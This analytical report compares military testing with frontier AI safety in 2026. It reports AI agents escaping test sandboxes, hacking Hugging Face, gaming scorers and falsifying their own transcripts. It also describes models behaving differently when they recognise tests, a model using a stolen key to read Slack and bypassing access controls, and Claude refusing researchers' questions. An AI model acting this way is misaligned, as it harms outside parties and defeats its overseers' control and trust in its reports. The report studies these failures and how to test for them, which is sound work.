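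Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because it would violate fundamental rights. It objected to autonomous weapons because, as Amodei wrote on 26 February, current frontier models were not reliable enough to power them and would endanger American troops and civilians. He did not oppose the weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research to make the models more reliable. He also said the Pentagon's latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on the two exceptions, according to Fortune (2026).

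The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers include weapons developers, a product they could not use for their work was a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. The restrictions he described are much broader than Anthropic's two exceptions and hard to reconcile with Claude's reported role in Maven.

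On 27 February, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, the radio station WFMD reported. Hegseth announced the same day that the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He issued the formal determination on 3 March.

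The war with Iran began the day after the announcement, and the Pentagon used Claude in it anyway. The six months ran out in late August, but the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other models on 11 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The Army kept Patriot in 2003 because nothing else could do its job, and the Pentagon may have kept Claude for a similar reason. The replacement models will need their own tests, because a good record with Claude is weak evidence of how another model will fail.

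### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, on defence contracts | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No, by two votes to one |
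| Outcome | Anthropic won in August | The Pentagon won on 25 September |
| Next step | Axios expected the government to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against them permanently in August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements about how AI should be used. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim".

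The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April, it refused to suspend the second designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges interfering in military purchasing during a war.

The court's September judgment depended more on Claude's behavior. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would breach its terms. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, and the court found that fear reasonable. The dissenting judge thought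 this law, too, applied only to malicious suppliers.

The court also accepted that Anthropic could influence Claude, finding it enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version after delivery, and that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals.

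On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before doing the analysis the law requires. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* also reports that they fear developers will stop setting safeguards if any limit the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

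On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the court to grant one because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court appears not to have decided by early December, so the second designation still stands.

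### Two meanings of reliability

Anthropic and the Pentagon both call Claude unreliable, but they worry about different failures. Anthropic fears that a model in control of a weapon will make a deadly mistake, while the Pentagon fears that a model will refuse a lawful order when lives depend on it. The designers of nuclear weapons faced a similar conflict, because the weapons had to always work when ordered and never detonate otherwise. A model trained to refuse harmful requests will probably refuse some legitimate ones.

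The Pentagon could measure how often a model refuses tasks. A few refusals at one agency show that it happens, but a commander needs to know the rate for the work at hand. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 representative tasks without a refusal would show that the model probably refuses fewer than one in 1,000. Mistakes are harder to count than refusals because a false summary may look correct. A contract that allows any lawful use settles who may decide what the model does, but it does not improve the model's performance.

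The court's point about updates applies to other suppliers too. Every developer trains its own model and could in theory change it, and the Pentagon wants quick updates. Claude's refusals and Anthropic's objections to particular uses are therefore better reasons to single out the company, but only if its rivals' models and terms differ.

OpenAI's terms with the Pentagon may not be very different from those Anthropic wanted. OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This is the company's own summary, and some of its employees had objected that it signed without the limits Anthropic wanted. The difference may lie in how each contract defines or enforces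 its limits.

### Testing AI agents for command and control

When the Pentagon announced Agent Network, it promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight". In August 2026, Richard and colleagues asked what such a promise can guarantee. They divide assurance into a claim about the system, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim in real use. They consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents. A programme's staff could run every required test and record the results honestly, yet still have little reason to expect the agents to behave the same way in the field.

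They identify eight assumptions behind established military testing, in four groups, and find that AI agents weaken all eight.

| Group | What testers normally assume | Why the assumption fails for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiable behaviour | The range of behaviour and inputs has known bounds, and connections to other systems are fixed | An agent chooses its own sources and tools while it works |
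| Stability | Repeated trials give similar results, old results stay valid, and the system keeps the same objective | Memory changes the agent, and its objective may shift under pressure |
| Composition | Tests of the parts predict how the whole will behave | Outputs that are valid separately can conflict, and failures are hard to trace to one part |
| Supervision | A person can understand the system and step in | Agents are opaque, adapt and delegate, so the operator knows less and has less time |

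The first two problems are easiest to see in a long task. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to prepare a battle plan and gets each one right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one spoils the plan, only about 82% of plans will be sound. In practice the errors are linked, because each output becomes the next input. One false report early on can cause errors in every later step, so testers have to examine the whole sequence, which Richard and colleagues call the trajectory.

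Repeated trials are also less informative when an agent has a memory. If a tester runs the same task 300 times and clears the memory each time, the trials show how the agent behaves when it has just started work. After a month with one headquarters, the agent has picked up that staff's habits and mistakes, even though nobody has changed its software.

Richard and colleagues propose ten narrower claims that a developer might be able to support. Three concern specifiable behaviour, three concern stability and four concern groups of agents working together. Besides the bounded missions and software limits discussed earlier, a developer might show that an agent reaches its answer by an acceptable sequence of steps, or that its results vary between runs by no more than a known amount. Some of the evidence can come only from real use, so they want officials to field agents in stages, watch for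 drifting goals and periodically remeasure normal behaviour. Officials would then have to keep renewing the decision to field an agent for as long as it is in service.

This is a sound way to narrow a claim that nobody can prove, but several of the methods it needs are immature. The study reviewed testing practices rather than an agent working in a headquarters. It also left supervision for later research, because assessing it requires experiments with human operators. That is a large gap, because the problems officials described at Minab included staff who expected too much of the software.

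### The October 2025 memorandum

Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, had concentrated on the model itself. They drew on the work of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, meaning the pursuit of unintended goals while hiding them. They wanted the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to test for at least eight kinds of behaviour:

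- disabling oversight
- trying to copy itself elsewhere
- deliberately underperforming
- sabotaging a task
- secretly reporting information to outsiders
- gaming a score
- secretly gaining access to restricted tools
- lying

They also proposed "control evaluations", in which testers assume that the model is working against its users and check whether the safeguards still work. These evaluations test the safeguards more than the model, so their results depend less on whether the model has revealed its real goals.

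Testing would begin in a controlled environment and then move to realistic operations, starting with unclassified information, few permissions and low stakes. A model that did something worrying would go back to the controlled environment for closer examination. Before the tests began, agencies would write down the results they expected. They could also make a production contract depend on passing the tests, because the Pentagon bought its prototypes under flexible agreements that allow such conditions. Fixing the standard in advance makes it harder to excuse a poor result later, as staff did in a Patriot test when they rewrote events to suit what the crews could do.

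Passing Pistillo and Stix's tests would not prove that a model was reliable. They compare the tests to a background check, which can uncover reasons for distrust but cannot guarantee good conduct. A pass would be even weaker evidence if the model could tell it was being tested. Pistillo and Stix also point out that a model can follow its developer's rules and still conflict with the goals of the government using it. For example, it may have learned to protect privacy and then be asked by an agency to gather intelligence. Claude's refusals may have come from this kind of conflict rather than from a hidden goal.

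The two proposals complement each other if agencies repeat the tests after delivery. A model could pass every test in the memorandum before delivery and then become part of an agent that gathers new tools and memories in service, the problem Richard and colleagues describe. The January 2026 AI strategy makes this harder by calling for suppliers to deliver new models within 30 days of release, which leaves little time to increase the stakes gradually.

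### Are the risks overstated?

Some analysts think that tests overstate the risk when competent people use the models. The Council on Foreign Relations paper discussed earlier raised this objection to simulated crises, in which models escalated less when told to be cautious. Pistillo and Stix themselves say that scheming by current models may not pose an imminent danger. A trained officer who uses a model to summarise reports, and checks the important ones, takes a much smaller risk than those experiments suggest.

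This is a fair objection to using an escalation score to forecast war, but it assumes that military users will be careful, and the evidence on that is mixed. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told the Los Angeles Times that users of tools such as Maven often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. At Central Command, former senior officers employed by Palantir keep the software running, which is a different job from teaching staff what it cannot do. Richard and colleagues warn against assuming that an operator's presence amounts to oversight.

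Better training would help, but it can also become an excuse for design problems, as it did with Patriot. If staff must prepare more than 1,000 targets for one day, training them to check each one carefully will not give them the time to do it. At ten minutes a target, 1,000 checks would take one reviewer about 21 eight-hour days, or a team of ten about two days.

Field data could show who is right, but the Pentagon would need to record how often models err in real work, how often users notice the errors, and what happens when users miss them. Some officials in GAO's review of military AI projects did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems after deployment.

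## What do AI developers do when their safety evidence falls short?

AI developers are better placed than the Pentagon to record how their models fail, because they train the models and usually run them on their own computers. Several times in 2026, OpenAI's records gave it reason to doubt its safeguards. Each time, its leaders could either stop work while rivals carried on or continue with less assurance than they wanted. Armed forces make much the same choice when an official accepts a known risk, but AI companies have mostly written their own rules for it.

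### What the companies had promised

Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in late 2023. Under them, each company tests whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability and applies stronger safeguards if it has.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines High capability as the level at which a model could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and Critical capability as the level at which it could create new ones. OpenAI applies these levels to biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. Models with High capability need safeguards before release. Those with Critical capability also need them during development, because they could do serious damage before any customer has used them.

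OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Like the Pentagon's definition of acceptable risk, this phrase sets no maximum. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The Pentagon assigns a named official to each level of risk and an independent tester to large programmes. At OpenAI, the advisers work for the company whose product they judge, and nobody represents outsiders whom a model might harm.

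OpenAI also allowed itself to loosen its requirements. AiNews quotes a clause that lets the company adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although OpenAI promises to check the situation rigorously first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally went further. It matched each level of capability with safeguards meant to keep the risk acceptable, and committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not provide them (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026, reasoning that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own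 AI safety pauses*.

Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In the racing model, a developer with a narrow lead behaves the same way.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the pledge with a safety roadmap and risk reports, and sets rules for outside review of the reports. The reports resemble the military duty to record a remaining hazard before accepting it, but they don't limit how large that hazard may be. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July, so anyone relying on a clause has to check that it still applies.

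In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has largely replaced firm commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic. He also credits the earlier versions with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks. Anthropic could answer that it would have misled people by leaving in place a pledge it no longer intended to keep. That is a good reason to withdraw the pledge openly, but doing so still removed a limit that the company had set before it knew what it would have to give up to comply.

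### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, without access to the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they escaped these restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services. An unreleased research model did most of the damage.

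*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. Many were stuck on impossible tasks and looking for a way to fool the test's automatic scorer. OpenAI later found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

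OpenAI had received warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, closed the gaps they knew about and rebuilt the affected service. Testing resumed within days. The leaders handling the July problem did not realise how significant the agents' communication was. On the USS *Gettysburg*, poorly reported failures of identification friend or foe (IFF) had played a similar part.

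An OpenAI alert prompted an investigation on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion. OpenAI connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI already had some safeguards that might have stopped the attack. It monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs and in most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The agents also lacked protections used in OpenAI's public products, because the testers wanted to see what the models could do without them. In later experiments, the public version's instructions and software setup reduced attempts to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold.

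Testing a model with fewer safeguards is reasonable if the test environment contains it, but if containment fails, the test itself can harm outsiders. The Pentagon requires an official to accept a risk before a test begins. A similar rule would have forced somebody at OpenAI to ask, before testing resumed in July, what would happen if the agents got out again.

### Who investigated?

OpenAI investigated itself, with advice from CrowdStrike, a security company. It also invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study how the agents had behaved. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood worked at OpenAI for a total of six days between late July and mid-August. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, and they used about $400,000 worth.

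OpenAI set the period the researchers could study. Their report did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, the company's investigation or its planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. The researchers could say whether anything important to their conclusions was missing, and they wrote that nothing was, apart from what they noted in the text.

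Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for giving them more data when they asked for it. They also acknowledge that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, a conflict that military investigators rarely face. They had this in mind while drafting and editing, but they stand by their conclusions.

The records were also difficult to use. The team had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of individual agents' work and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. Some of the agents under investigation had falsified parts of their own records, with small-scale changes in about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated. Recorded data was vital to the *Vincennes* inquiry, but such data is much less useful if the machine under investigation can alter it.

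A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* blamed OpenAI for restrictive terms and wanted investigators with the access and independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. METR's own proposal is similar in some respects. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead the most serious investigations, or at least review them in depth. They would run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data, and assess whether the planned fixes address the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

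METR already had reason to think the problem extended beyond OpenAI. In May, it had published a report on 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, including by escaping from test environments and trying to hide what they had done. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all supplied models and private information for the report.

### What OpenAI held back

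OpenAI restricted its own work at least five times in 2026.

| Problem | What OpenAI restricted | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations missed failures in a model built for long tasks | Staff access to the model | Until new tests and monitoring were ready, then limited access |
| Agents escaped and hacked Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for a large run |
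| Tests could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra | Internal work below a new security standard | From 7 August, until each kind of work met the standard |
| A research model in training reached the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| GPT-6.1 Astra needed more time to meet safety standards | Its release | Still held back on 18 November |

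OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication had increased during a reinforcement learning run that helped to produce the research model. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and learns from scores, and the scores had rewarded some of the behaviour that later caused the incident.

The first case in the table had looked like a success. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, explained how the company had noticed new kinds of failure during limited internal use, paused access and improved its tests. On the same day, OpenAI's investigators worked out that the company's own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

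Astra, a separate model, had no part in the attack. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability. A model with that capability could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements. It acted because it lacked evidence of safety, without waiting for proof of danger. Drell's panel had recommended the same burden of proof for nuclear weapons in 1990.

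OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers used the time to separate research systems from one another and from the internet, and to extend monitoring to all training and evaluation in which the company's stronger models use tools. Monitored work needs roughly 20% more computing. If responders cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. The company also clarified who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

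By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical. It judged the new safeguards good enough for release anyway and began rolling the model out two days later, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in 12 still got past the model's own refusals, although OpenAI has other protections behind them.

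A second test gave models a chance to cheat on hard or impossible tasks by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement, but OpenAI's post does not give the number of tests. If there were 100, then by the 3/n rule Astra's true rate could still be as high as 3%, and 1,200 agents would be expected to make about 36 attempts at that rate. OpenAI also based the test on the July incident, so a model could pass it and still exceed its permissions in a different setting.

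### The second pause

On 20 September, a configuration error gave a research model in training limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that new monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, the agents had been active for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate.

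OpenAI also replayed the July records through the expanded system, which raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is weaker evidence than the live detection, because OpenAI had used its review of the incident to improve a monitor's ability to spot the behaviour involved, which may have helped the system pass.

Before training resumed on 1 October, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of the rebuilt environment. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some of the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired those flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. It did not claim that no route exists, which testing could not have proved.

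OpenAI has also reviewed its models' earlier activity. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. As with the Army's Patriot scores, a later review showed that the first count was unreliable.

The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it was holding the model back, and wrote that its new requirements slow releases.

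### Safety cases and outside checks

Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases to justify deploying a system, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). OpenAI wants to use them earlier. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability may bring unexpected behaviour.

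The guidelines address several of the faults investigators had found. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks for flawed training tasks, penalties for cheating, transcripts that nobody can alter, and automatic pauses after serious alerts. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level of recognition that blocks further progress. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a model that met them would still need a separate argument that it is safe for staff or customers to use.

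By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board's committee oversees them. The Pentagon's risk matrix allows less discretion over who must sign.

A detailed safety case can still depend on an assumption that its writers never questioned, such as the belief that a test environment had no way out. Someone outside the team is more likely to notice that assumption. But if that person reports to the executive who wants the release, they may face the kind of pressure that Hawley's team felt to support a conditional release of Patriot.

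Evaluators who work inside a company but answer to another organisation could reduce that pressure. A pilot review by METR and Redwood suggests what they might find. According to The Straits Times, the two organisations found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. An auditor with a right to return could do so without needing another invitation.

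State law fills some gaps in the voluntary frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document that matches its practices to the California law and to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California law makes it riskier for developers to ignore a published promise, but each developer still chooses the thresholds in its own framework, so a company can comply by following a weak one.

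### Did competition prevent restraint?

OpenAI's conduct shows that a company in a race can stop. It paused training twice and held back a finished product's successor, and its August announcements don't mention any rival that had agreed to wait. OpenAI wrote that the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It could be exaggerating, but pausing large training runs is expensive, and two weeks is a meaningful delay when developers release new models every few months.

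OpenAI's response to the earlier warnings is less encouraging. When staff noticed agents misbehaving in May and early July, OpenAI continued testing or soon resumed it. The long pauses came after the agents had attacked another company and reached OpenAI's own research systems. By then, stopping protected OpenAI as well as the public, and commanders likewise tend to reject equipment that endangers their own troops. The pauses are therefore little evidence of what a company would do if only strangers were at risk.

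Anthropic's February decision is more direct evidence that competition lowers standards. The company gave up its pledge in advance, without an accident or failed test forcing it to reconsider, because it expected others not to match it. The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy similarly treated slowness as a greater risk than imperfect alignment before any particular system was at issue. Competition seems to have affected what developers were willing to promise more than how they reacted once a failure was public.

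GPT-6.1 Astra is the best test so far of whether a developer will hold back a model without a public failure, because OpenAI apparently acted on its own test results. But the decision became public about a week after the September breach, when the company was under intense scrutiny. Customers could also still buy the original Astra, so holding back the upgrade cost OpenAI less than having nothing to sell would have. A harder test would be a company that privately finds a serious fault in its only competitive model just as a rival is about to release a better model.

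## Where does the comparison with frontier AI break down?

OpenAI's safety reviews and the Pentagon's rules on risk acceptance both deal with systems that may fail in ways nobody has found. But a frontier model is very different from a missile battery, and the differences weaken or invalidate some of the lessons developers could take from the military record and strengthen others.

### A weapon has one job

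Patriot's engineers knew its worst errors would be to shoot down a friendly aircraft or miss a hostile missile. The Pentagon's safety standard depends on such knowledge, because engineers must list hazards before they can rate them. A frontier model has no single function, so nobody can write a definitive list of the harms it might cause.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives examples from simulated coding work. When a user asked why notifications were arriving twice, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read messages on Slack, a workplace chat system. When a user asked for fake accounts in a test workspace, Astra bypassed the access controls to create them. Few engineers would have listed either action as a hazard of such ordinary requests. OpenAI's own list of categories of misaligned behaviour is still growing, and has gone from six to 11.

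Listing hazards in advance therefore protects people less from a general model than from a weapon. It regains much of its value when the model has a narrow job, such as summarising maintenance records, because engineers can then describe what could go wrong.

Armed forces also have long experience managing soldiers, who are general-purpose agents that nobody can verify. They give recruits limited duties, supervise them and widen their responsibilities gradually. This approach may be a better guide to managing an AI agent than the rules for missiles. But the threat of prison does not deter software as it does soldiers, and a flaw in an AI model's judgement can appear in every copy at once, unlike a flaw in one recruit's.

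### Systems that can recognise a test

A brittle classifier fails because it cannot do its task in new conditions. A capable agent can also fail by skilfully doing something nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It may also recognise that it is being tested. More realistic trials would have exposed the faults of the Mark 14 torpedo because it had no way to detect a test and behave differently.

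In a civilian precedent, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Researchers exposed the gap between test and road emissions by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas evaluation awareness can arise in AI models without anyone intending it.

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published a study of covert misbehaviour in models such as o3, which write out their reasoning before they act. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn (2025), describes how the researchers checked whether awareness of being tested affected the models' behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when they removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning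 that lacked them. Both effects were partial, perhaps because deleting the words does not delete whatever produced them. Some of the training meant to make o3 behave better also at least doubled its awareness of being tested, so its test results may have improved partly because it recognised the tests.

In March 2026, OpenAI published a follow-up by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya on an earlier stage of o3's training, when the model was learning to solve hard problems and had received no safety training. The share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on those tests. Yet in many of the tests, misbehaviour stayed about as high or increased.

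In one of their tests, which tempts a model to falsify a log, the late-stage version reasoned about graders or monitors 54.9% of the time and misbehaved 95.2% of the time. The released o3 reasoned about them 2.7% of the time and misbehaved 0.7% of the time. The researchers could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about graders.

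Newer models are better at spotting tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model did best. Because the models were asked, these scores don't show whether they consider the question unprompted. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months.

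Anthropic's Fable 5.2 provides a more direct sign that awareness changes behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. Adding one line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. The experiment used one task and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

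### What awareness does to test evidence

Apollo tested Astra for three days before its release. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 attempts (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 50.6% of samples across Apollo's tests at the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation.

In the worst case, Astra would never falsify data when it recognised a test. If it recognised half of the 10,000 attempts as tests, all 17 falsifications came from the other 5,000, and its falsification rate when it doesn't suspect a test is 0.34%. If it recognised 99% of them without saying so, the 17 came from 100 attempts, and that rate is 17%. Both cases would produce the same test score of 17 in 10,000. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either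 direction.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who compared how six models responded to warnings they should have respected, in a test and in roughly similar situations from real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) also finds that different ideas about a test have different effects on behaviour, so testers cannot adjust every score by a fixed amount.

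A model may also treat a real setting as a test. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cyber exercises where somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly. Its reasoning often included the possibility that the setting was simulated, so it might show more restraint with real targets. But other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before some real security incidents.

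Evaluation awareness therefore weakens the military lesson that realistic trials will find the faults, but strengthens the lesson that a record of actual use deserves more trust than a test score. Developers can reply that they are making tests harder for models to recognise and training away the misbehaviour they find. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the July incident, doubts that this training solves the problem. Transformer quotes him as saying that the fall of specific misbehaviours to nearly zero in Astra looks like "whack-a-mole", with the underlying cause still in place.

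### Faults that every copy shares

Every Patriot battery with the same software had the clock error that proved fatal at Dhahran, but only those that ran for many hours were in danger. Weapons that share software are therefore only partly comparable to a frontier model, which can serve hundreds of millions of people and thousands of organisations at once.

Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use software that has a 1% chance of a dangerous hidden flaw. If the programs are unrelated, about 100 hospitals will have a flaw. If all the hospitals use one model, there is a 99% chance that none has a flaw and a 1% chance that all do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but if 100 hospitals had to close, the others could take their patients, while nobody could replace all 10,000.

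A mild version of this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it excessively flattering to users around the world. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

Copies of a model can also influence one another. Missiles of one type can all fail on the same day, but one faulty missile does not cause the others to change target. In tests that resembled the July incident, 43% of a sample of Sol's attempts included speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. In a separate test, OpenAI planted improper instructions on a simulated message board. Sol followed them in 52% of attempts and Astra in none.

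The military warning about common software applies more strongly to frontier AI. The best counterargument is that one repair can reach every user at once, which no army can match with equipment in the field. Many faults will also appear only for some customers, because customers give a model different instructions and tools. But neither point helps much until somebody notices the fault.

### Withdrawing a model

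A developer that runs a model on its own computers can quickly return every user to an earlier version, so there is less reason to expect the model's faults to last for years, as they can in fielded military systems. OpenAI began removing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users three days after releasing it. The Army took ten days to get corrected software to Dhahran during a war, and the American government left older nuclear weapons without modern safety devices for decades.

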